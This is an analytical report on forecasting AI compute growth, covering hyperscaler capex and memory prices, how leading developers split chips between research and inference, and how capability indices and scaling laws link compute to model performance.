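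Another part of capex replaces old equipment, so it adds less to the fleet than the same spending on expansion would. Epoch AI tried to exclude replacements by measuring the growth in Microsoft's physical assets instead of its capex. IT equipment made up 57% of that growth in the second half of 2025, and buildings made up 39%. This method understates how much Microsoft spends on computers, because computers wear out sooner than buildings.

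None of these figures separates AI chips from ordinary servers, and spending on ordinary servers is rising too. The market research firm IDC is raising its forecasts for servers without AI chips because AI agents need them as well (IDC, *Servers Market Insights*). Chipmakers' revenue is the best check on how much of the spending goes to AI chips. In 2025, chip spending grew at nearly the same rate as capex, so chips' share of capex stayed roughly steady.

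### Dearer memory

Rising memory prices are the most serious problem for a 2027 forecast, because a company that pays more for the same memory reports higher capex but gets no extra compute. Every server contains working memory (DRAM), and an AI chip also has stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that contract prices for server DRAM will rise about 270% in 2026, after a 64% rise in the second half of 2025.

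Epoch AI's price-performance trend misses most of this increase. It ends in 2025, covers the price of the chip but not the rest of the server, and uses a single price for nearly every chip throughout its sales life.

Spending can rise much faster than the number of machines it buys. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise 92%, from $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while shipments rise only 36%. The average AI server would therefore cost about 41% more. IDC forecasts a similar gap for all servers in 2026, with revenue up 54% and shipments up about 12%. Some of the higher price per server pays for faster machines, so the gap is not all inflation. TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion spending plan, or 13%, to more expensive components.

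TrendForce's estimate of memory's share of capex is much higher, at 47% in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Its August forecast had capex growing 50% in 2027, so every $100 of capex in 2026 would become $150 in 2027. Spending on memory would rise from $47 to $102, which is more than the entire increase in capex, and spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48.

That is hard to believe. If capex reaches about $1.3 trillion in 2027, as forecast in August, memory would account for nearly $900 billion of it, more than three quarters of TrendForce's forecast for worldwide server sales that year. That would leave little for processors, even though Nvidia's high margins make them expensive. The direction is surely right, but the 68% figure is not safe to use in a forecast.

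A more careful estimate uses the growth seen in 2026. With capex growing 84%, the compute bought would have grown 2.7× under the 49% trend, but it has grown about 2.5×. Each dollar of capex therefore bought about 36% more compute than a year earlier, the same rate as in the 8-bit calculation. At that rate, the compute bought in 2027 would grow by 1.60 × 1.36, or 2.2×.

Even this figure may be too high. TrendForce raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60% because of more expensive servers, component shortages and advance payments to suppliers, none of which adds compute. Using the original 50% gives 2.0×. A reasonable range for 2027 is therefore 2.0× to 2.4×, or 66 to 79 million H100e if the 2026 estimate is right.

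We can test that range against server shipments. If shipments grow 36%, the average AI server must deliver 1.5 to 1.8 times as much compute as in 2026 to reach it. Blackwell chips were about 2.5 times as fast as their predecessors. If Rubin brings a similar gain, between a third and a half of the AI servers sold in 2027 would need to use it or something equally fast. If Rubin starts late, growth would fall toward or below the bottom of the range.

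### Leases

Companies can lease computing capacity instead of buying it, and they report these leases in different ways. A finance lease gives a company the use of an asset for most of its life, so accountants treat it much like a purchase. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent. Epoch AI found that Microsoft includes the value of new finance leases in the capex it announces, Meta includes only its repayments on them, and Alphabet (Google's parent) and Oracle count only cash purchases. To make the companies comparable, Epoch AI adds cash spending to new finance leases. This total leaves out operating leases, so it understates the capacity the companies control.

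A change in accounting can affect whether a lease counts as capex. From its 2027 financial year, Microsoft will assume that its data centers last 25 years instead of 15. American companies commonly treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least 75% of an asset's life. A 15-year lease would cover all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so it could drop out of Microsoft's capex even though the building and its chips were the same.

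A company's capex also leaves out what its joint venture partners spend. Meta has agreed to put up 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, then lease the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. The other 80%, about $33 billion, comes from its partners and won't appear in Meta's capex.

The opposite error is to count the same chips twice. When Amazon buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, the purchase appears in Amazon's capex and the rent appears in Anthropic's compute spending, so adding the two inflates the total. It is safer to count each chip once, under its owner, and use rental spending only to work out who uses it.

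Leases missing from capex appear in the notes to a company's accounts, which list new leases and those that haven't begun. Google's leases that had yet to start, together with similar obligations, totaled $152 billion at the end of September. For the world as a whole, chip sales avoid the problem because a chipmaker sells each chip only once, no matter how many companies later lease it.

### Payment and opening dates

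Money spent this year often pays for capacity that opens next year or later. If a company's capex grows 70% a year and takes a year to become working capacity, last year's smaller budget paid for the data centers that open this year. Dividing this year's capex by this year's new capacity would then make each gigawatt look 70% more expensive than it was.

Companies can also receive equipment before paying for it, as Microsoft did in the second half of 2025, when its unpaid bills for physical assets rose by about $16 billion. Its assets grew by $3 billion more than Epoch AI's measure of its capex. Without the increase in unpaid bills, they would have grown by $13 billion less than capex, because the company was also retiring old equipment.

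Some suppliers now want money up front to guarantee deliveries, so buyers spend cash in 2026 or 2027 on parts that arrive later. These advance payments have the opposite effect from unpaid bills. Google's future purchase commitments had reached $924 billion by the end of September, more than four times its 2026 capex. Those commitments include energy and other supplies as well as equipment, and Google will take years to pay for them.

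Capex is best compared with the power or number of chips that a company has switched on. Microsoft reported adding another gigawatt in the quarter to June, and said that in its largest regions the time between a GPU's arrival and its first use had fallen by nearly half over the year. In October it cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the cut is weak evidence about how much compute Microsoft wants.

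### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, rent most of their compute, so their spending figures have to be interpreted differently. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of almost $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's is growing 3×. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

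A hyperscaler's capex pays for new chips, while a developer's rental bill pays for all the chips it is using. Multiplying the bill's growth by the growth in price-performance therefore estimates how fast the developer's whole fleet is growing. OpenAI's bill grows 3× a year and price-performance grows 1.49×, so its fleet should grow about 4.5× a year. OpenAI's power disclosures imply that its fleet grew 4.6× in 2025, so the method works well there. The same method gives about 6× a year for Anthropic.

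The estimate for Anthropic is less certain. Rental prices rose in early 2026, so new contracts may have bought less compute per dollar than the trend suggests. Epoch AI also notes that Anthropic plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Payments for a new data center can follow a different schedule from rent.

Comparing the two companies' compute spending directly is also risky. When cloud companies sell access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the computing capacity. Epoch AI found that OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent capacity before 2026. The ratio of their spending before then therefore overstates Anthropic's fleet relative to the compute running OpenAI's models, because only Anthropic's spending included inference sold through cloud companies.

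## Working out what the chips are used for

If OpenAI had used all 1.74 million H100e it had at the end of 2025 for a single training run, the run would have performed about 9 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days at 33% utilization. That is 18 times as many as Grok 4 took. No known run has been nearly that large, because developers use most of their chips to serve users or run experiments. Outside the frontier developers, many more chips do unrelated work, such as choosing which ads and videos to show people.

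### Who uses the world's compute

Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much compute an AI developer uses, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs use. The AI Chip Users explorer, which Epoch AI launched in September 2026, estimates how much compute five leading developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column below shows each central estimate as a share of the 16 million H100e that were probably running worldwide.

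| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total. If buyers take two quarters instead of one to install chips, OpenAI's share rises to 15% and the combined share to about 47%. The combined share doesn't rise further because a longer delay also lowers the estimates for Google and Meta, which are based on the chips those companies had bought. Either way, the five probably used less than half of the world's compute, as Epoch AI had concluded in May from rougher figures.

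The estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, involves the most guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which about 3.4 million were probably running. Its finance chief said that around half of its machine learning compute went to Google Cloud, which sells computing power and AI models to other companies. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half, because Cloud also sells access to Gemini, and 57% of the other half:

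3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Google discloses neither percentage, and plausible values for the two give DeepMind between 32% and 67% of the running fleet. SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind took 40% of Google's compute. That would be 80% of the non-cloud half, leaving 20% of that half for the Gemini chatbot, search, ads, maps and everything else, which seems too little.

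At Meta, the AI lab competes for chips with recommender systems, which are also large neural networks and pick the posts, videos and ads each user sees. Meta credits them with much of a 30% rise over a year in the time people spent watching Instagram videos. Analysts estimate that recommenders use about half of Meta's compute. Meta earns over $200 billion a year from ads, so it has good reason to keep giving them plenty of chips.

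Nobody has a full breakdown of who uses the compute outside the five developers. Epoch AI lists likely users, including smaller language model developers, companies that run open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), and people working on image generation, biology and robotics.

The explorer counts the compute that cloud companies use to sell Anthropic's models, but probably not the compute they use to sell OpenAI's. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%. This choice matters more as cloud sales grow, and they brought in perhaps 20–25% of Anthropic's inference revenue in 2025. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) draws on Anthropic's 2026 filing for its stock market listing and puts the cloud marketplaces' share at more than 40% of all revenue.

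### Research, training runs and inference

OpenAI's spending is the clearest evidence of how a frontier developer divides its compute. In the table, R&D (research and development) includes experiments and training new models.

| OpenAI's compute spending | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | about $5 billion | about $8 billion | 1.6× |
| Inference | about $1.8 billion | about $8 billion | 4.5× |
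| Total | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4× |

R&D took almost three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Compute grew faster than spending because a dollar bought more of it in 2025. If each year's spending split also applied to the chips in use at the end of that year, OpenAI's R&D fleet roughly tripled, from about 280,000 to 870,000 H100e, while its inference fleet grew more than eightfold, from about 100,000 to 870,000. The whole fleet grew 4.5×, so a forecaster who applied that rate to R&D would have overestimated its growth by about half.

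Only a small part of R&D compute goes into the final training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimated that these runs cost about $500 million for the models OpenAI released from April 2024 to March 2025, or 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D costs when they went public. Final runs took about 23% of the R&D compute budget at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. To estimate the cost of a run, Denain and Wu divide its operations by the speed a chip actually achieves, which gives chip-hours, then multiply by the rental price. For a run of 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at 25% utilization and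 $2 an hour, the cost is

10²⁵ / (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $22 million

The input ranges are wide, at 15–35% for utilization and $1.50–$3 for the price, so the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one family of video models and falls to about 12% without it. Neither Chinese company is at the frontier, so the direct evidence about frontier developers comes from one company in one year.

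These are also shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. If final runs achieve twice the utilization of experiments, their 10% share of OpenAI's spending becomes about 18% of the operations.

Even so, the shares account for most of the gap between OpenAI's fleet and the largest known training run. R&D gets half of the fleet's 9 × 10²⁷ operations, and a tenth of that half is about 4 × 10²⁶, close to the 5 × 10²⁶ used to train Grok 4.

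A bigger fleet doesn't guarantee a bigger final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although its R&D budget was growing. OpenAI had found that it could get more from additional training after the main run, and competition left it little time to scale that up.

Anthropic spent a larger share of its 2025 compute budget on R&D than OpenAI did. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D, about 60% of the total, and $2.7 billion on inference. Its newer accounts combine the two costs, which together came to 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

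The 58% includes research as well as the cost of serving customers. In 2025, inference cost Anthropic about 59 cents for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, inference would have taken the whole third-quarter bill and left nothing for research, so it must have become cheaper relative to revenue. Inference took about half of the bill if it cost 30 cents per dollar of revenue, and about three quarters if it cost 45 cents.

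Developers' own use of AI makes the split harder to measure. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. An agent that writes code for an experiment uses inference to do research, so one company could reasonably count its compute as inference and another as research.

### Moving chips between companies and products

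Most AI chips can run any developer's models, so compute can change hands much faster than anyone can build it. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which had acquired xAI. The site has about 280,000 H100e, equal to almost a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. The deal moved this compute from one frontier developer to another without adding to the world's total.

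Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. We can estimate the size of that part from the price in another SpaceX contract. According to Epoch AI, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October for 110,000 GPUs, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. That comes to $4.50 an hour for each H100e. At the same price, Anthropic's payment would cover about 380,000 H100e, or Colossus 1 plus another 100,000 H100e.

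The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the rental price used. Long contracts in August 2025 typically cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. At those rates, Anthropic's payment would cover more than a million H100e, which was most of SpaceX's fleet. Converting 2026 rental deals into chips at 2025 prices could overstate the number of chips by a factor of three.

Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX runs through May 2029 but can be cancelled, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). The rent would come to about $45 billion over three years. Anthropic has since signed further deals with SpaceX, which bring the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

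SpaceX's contracts with other companies leave less of its new computing capacity for its own AI lab, SpaceXAI. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to grow from about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026 to 1.8 million by early 2027. Google's contract for 280,000 H100e would take 40% of that increase, and a smaller contract with the startup Reflection AI would take a little more. Counting all of SpaceX's chips as SpaceXAI's would overstate the compute used for its Grok models and miss some of the compute used for Claude.

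Moving work between different kinds of chips takes more effort. Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Forlini describes the software Anthropic built to decide which work runs on which chips, which Anthropic says took years of significant investment. A developer without similar software would find it harder to use whatever chips became available to rent.

A developer can also free chips by closing a product. *The Compute Crunch*, a newsletter by saanyaojha, says OpenAI shelved its video generator, Sora, partly for this reason, but gives no figure for the compute saved. Closures like this let a company serve more users of its other products, or do more research, without adding chips.

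### Serving users or training the next model

A developer can't add many chips to its fleet over a few months, so chips that serve users are unavailable for research. Serving users brings in revenue now, while research earns nothing until the next model is ready. But a developer that neglects research may soon have a worse product than its competitors.

Suppose that a fleet grows by a factor of *G*, that inference uses a share *s* of it at the start, and that inference compute grows by a factor of *I*. R&D gets whatever is left:

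growth in R&D compute = (*G* − *s* × *I*) / (1 − *s*)

For a fleet that starts with an even split and grows 4×, this simplifies to 8 − *I*. If inference compute also grows 4×, so does R&D compute. If inference compute grows 6×, R&D compute doubles, and if inference compute grows 7×, R&D compute doesn't grow.

Buying enough chips for both is risky because developers have to order capacity a year or two ahead. saanyaojha quotes an example from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue reached only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. Amodei preferred to order less and risk being unable to meet demand.

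Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record spending. Anthropic turned to short-term rentals and blamed $5 billion of this more expensive compute for most of the fall in its third-quarter profit margin, according to *Anthropic*, Sacra's profile of the company. A developer that can't find or afford such rentals has to limit usage or take chips from research.

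No frontier developer has published how it splits its 2026 compute between R&D and other uses, so a forecast should include several possible splits. When a fleet grows 4×, R&D compute grows 2.8× if R&D's share falls from 50% to 35%, but 4.8× if the share rises to 60%. That difference is as large as many disagreements about how fast the fleet will grow.

### How long the leaders can outgrow the industry

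OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's fleet by taking a larger share of it, which can't go on forever. They had between 18% and 24% of running compute at the end of 2025, depending on the installation delay. Epoch AI worked through a simple case in which the two start with 20% and grow 4× a year while the world's fleet grows 3×:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The share doubles in about two and a half years (ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4) and passes 80% within five.

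The limit on new chips comes sooner. In a year of 4× growth, the two developers add three times their existing fleet. If the world's fleet grows by a factor of *g*, it adds (*g* − 1) times its existing size. The developers' share of the new chips is therefore their share of the fleet at the start of the year multiplied by 3 / (*g* − 1). The table shows this share if the world's fleet grows 3×, and if it grows by the slower 2.5× that recent chip sales suggest.

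| Year | Share of fleet at year-end (world grows 3×) | Share of new chips (3×) | Share of fleet at year-end (world grows 2.5×) | Share of new chips (2.5×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 27% | 30% | 32% | 40% |
| 2027 | 36% | 40% | 51% | 64% |
| 2028 | 47% | 53% | 82% | 102% |
| 2029 | 63% | 71% | impossible | impossible |
| 2030 | 84% | 95% | impossible | impossible |

If the world's fleet of AI chips grows 2.5× a year, OpenAI and Anthropic would need more than all the new chips in 2028 to keep growing 4× a year. In practice they would have to slow down earlier, because Google, Meta and others want chips for their own models, and long contracts tie up much of the existing supply. If the two could get at most half of the new chips, their 4× growth would end in 2027 if the world's fleet grows 2.5× a year, or in 2028 if it grows 3×.

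They have enough revenue to keep bidding for now. Their combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). Sacra counts about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments by Anthropic alone, half of it due before 2031.

Once the leaders can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their growth has to fall to the industry's rate unless the industry speeds up. For the world's fleet to keep growing 4× a year, purchases of compute would also have to grow 4× a year. With price-performance improving 1.49× a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7× a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy.

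A slowdown is therefore the safer assumption for the late 2020s, but progress wouldn't stop. At 2.5× a year, a developer's fleet would still grow 16-fold in three years, compared with 64-fold at 4×. A reasonable forecast is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets will grow about 4× in 2026, then slow toward the world's rate during 2027 or 2028.

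## Predicting what a model gains from more compute

A developer that trains its next model with ten times the compute will almost certainly get a better one. To forecast how much better, we need a measure of capability, and two are widely used. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results on dozens of benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one score. The time horizon, from the research group METR, is the length of task a model can complete.

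### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful for only one to three years. Early models score close to 0% and later ones close to 100%, and at either extreme the scores can't separate a good model from a slightly better one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and linked them with an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

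expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A steep slope means the benchmark's problems are about equally hard, so scores climb quickly once models reach that level.

OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American high school mathematics contest, behaves roughly like a benchmark with a difficulty of 138 and a slope of 0.2. With those values, the curve predicts scores of 17%, 50% and 92% for models at 130, 138 and 150. In Epoch AI's published results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) scored 7%, DeepSeek-R1 (138) scored 53% and GPT-5 (150) scored 87%. The curve predicts scores fairly well, but it can easily miss by ten points.

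Ho and colleagues' software started every capability and difficulty at zero, then adjusted them until the curves fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks as closely as possible. It used no information about release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves.

The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It now fits the index with Bayesian statistics, which give better-justified uncertainty estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Each refit can change old scores. GPT-5 mini scored 144.1 in an early version and 145.9 in the September 2026 data, so comparing scores from different versions is a mistake.

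In early November 2026 the highest score was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI's trend line for that date was at about 168, and the new record was at the top of its 90% range of 164 to 174.

A single measure of overall capability doesn't show how a model's performance varies across tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability implied and worse on one that uses images. Developers can also train with particular benchmarks in mind, which inflates their models' scores on those benchmarks.

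### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve of the probability of success against the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

A model with a time horizon of ten hours completes only about half of the tasks that take people ten hours. The model itself may finish in minutes. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long as the horizon for 50% success.

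The best models are nearly too capable for this measure. METR (2026) noted in January that even its expanded set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Without failures on long tasks, researchers can't tell at what task length a model's success rate falls to 50%. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with a 95% range of 6 to 98 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

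The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon.

The five-point rule gives a rough estimate of where the frontier is now. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 19 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on the ECI, which is 3.8 doublings, or a factor of 14. Multiplying Opus 4.6's horizon by 14 gives about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. But the uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon alone widens that estimate to between two weeks and eight months. Nobody has checked the five-point rule at this level either, so the ECI is the safer measure for 2026 models.

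Neither scale has units that are all equally valuable to a user. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has evenly spaced units like a thermometer's, so a straight line on a chart can't show whether progress is steady, speeding up or slowing. That objection rules out claims such as "this model is twice as good", but it matters less for a forecast that a model will reach an ECI of 180 and score about 90% on some named test, because we can check the forecast against the results.

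### From training compute to loss

For the first and traditionally largest stage of training, called pre-training, there is a formula linking compute to results. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when text passes through the network, and training triples that, so the total is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

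where *C* is compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so it took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward *N*. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would make that figure 18 times too high.

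The measure of success in pre-training is loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data or compute. The best-known one comes from the Chinchilla team:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. The table uses a 2024 refit of the constants, with *E* = 1.817, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Each row uses ten times the compute of the row above, with model size and data each growing by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

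| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall from row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.023 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 2.7%, which means the typical probability the model gives the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. Each further tenfold increase removes about a third of the loss that more compute can still remove, so each step gains less than the one before, even though it uses ten times as much compute.

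The last row's compute is close to what was used to train Grok 4, but the row isn't a prediction of Grok 4's loss. Its compute is a thousand times Chinchilla's, and the constants apply only to DeepMind's 2022 data and methods.

### How the scaling laws changed

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell smoothly as model size, data and compute grew, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They also concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. For the next two years, developers built very large models and trained them on too little data.

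Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Their model, Chinchilla, was trained with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, and outperformed it. Pearce and Song (2024) traced much of the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving some parameters out of their counts. This omission matters most in small models like those Kaplan's team studied.

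The Chinchilla paper also had an error. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) reconstructed its data from a chart and found that the published constants didn't fit it. The stated uncertainty was also so small that justifying it would have taken more than 600,000 training runs, but the Chinchilla team had probably done fewer than 500. The refit used above is from Besiroglu and colleagues. With the original constants, the first tenfold increase would lower predicted loss by 0.072 instead of 0.053.

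Developers no longer follow Chinchilla's recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter, because it ignores the compute needed to run the model after training. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 2,000 per parameter. The formula gives a loss of 2.02 for a model of that size trained on that much data, and a balanced model could reach the same loss with about a fifth of the training compute. But a 70-billion-parameter model takes almost nine times as much compute to run as the 8B model, and for a company with many users, that saving far outweighs the extra training. A forecaster who assumes that all new training compute goes toward the lowest possible loss will therefore overestimate how much the loss will fall.

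### From loss to tasks

Loss doesn't directly measure what users want from a model. It is an average over every token in the text, and most tokens are easy to predict, so a small change in loss can accompany a large change on the few tokens that determine whether an answer is right.

Long tasks magnify small improvements. Suppose a model must get all 500 steps of a task right, and better training raises its reliability on each step from 99% to 99.5%. Its chance of finishing rises from 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, to 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or 8%. On a five-step task, the same improvement only raises the success rate from 95% to 98%. The improvement would therefore look like a sudden leap on a benchmark of long tasks but would barely change the score on a benchmark of short ones. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent leaps turn into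 smooth curves when the test gives partial credit. Partial credit makes progress easier to forecast, but it also rewards incomplete programs that are of little use to a customer who needs a working one.

A developer can predict a model's benchmark score in two stages, first predicting loss from compute and then score from loss. Meta's researchers did this for Llama 3 in 2024. They extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the largest model's score on a set of science questions. The method needs small models that already get some answers right. If they all score zero, many different curves fit the data, and a forecaster can't tell which task models will learn to do next.

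Predicting a model's gains from a curve of loss against pre-training compute also assumes that training methods stay the same. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used far more pre-training compute than GPT-4o, scored 38% on OTIS Mock AIME, compared with about 6% for GPT-4o. But OpenAI's o1 had already scored 73% two months earlier, which no such curve would have predicted. The model was one of the first reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer.

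### Growth in training compute

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows 5× per year, with a 90% range of 4× to 6×. It has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, training for longer and switching to better chips. These gains multiply, so a developer that uses 2.5 times as many chips, each 1.5 times as fast, and trains for a third longer gets 2.5 × 1.5 × 1.33, or about 5 times the compute. Training time is the hardest of the three to keep increasing, because a very long run produces a model that is outdated by the time it finishes.

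Epoch AI also finds that training costs have risen 3.5× a year. Dividing the 5× yearly growth in training compute by 3.5 gives a 1.43× yearly gain in compute per dollar, close to the 1.4× growth in chip price-performance measured with 8-bit rates. That agreement makes the 5× figure more believable, at least for the years with good data.

The recent data are poor. OpenAI stopped publishing parameter and token counts for its flagship models with GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic and Google don't publish them either. Without those counts, outsiders can't use the 6*ND* formula and have to estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, if a developer mentions them. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was still the largest known run a year after its release in July 2025. If the compute used in the largest run had kept growing 5× a year from there, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷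 FLOP by November 2026.

A training run that size was feasible. If OpenAI's fleet grows fourfold in 2026, the run would take about an eighth of the fleet for 90 days. But feasibility is weak evidence of an actual run, since OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 even as its fleet grew. The 5× trend is well supported up to 2025, but extending it through 2026 is an assumption.

### Reinforcement learning

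When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published a chart in which accuracy on a mathematics contest rose by roughly the same amount each time reinforcement learning compute was multiplied by a given factor. The compute axis had no numbers, so nobody else could use the chart to forecast.

Khatri and colleagues supplied numbers in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), after experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

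score = *S* + (*T* − *S*) / (1 + (*M* / *C*)^*k*)

*S* is the score before reinforcement learning, *T* is the ceiling, *M* is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and *k* sets how sharply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point after 10,000 GPU-hours, with *k* = 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute (GPU-hours) | Score |
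|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds 16 points, but the next tenfold increase adds only about 3. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the early part of a run and correctly predicted the rest, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. They also found that training methods differ in the best performance they can reach, so a method that looks best in a small experiment can do worse than others at scale.

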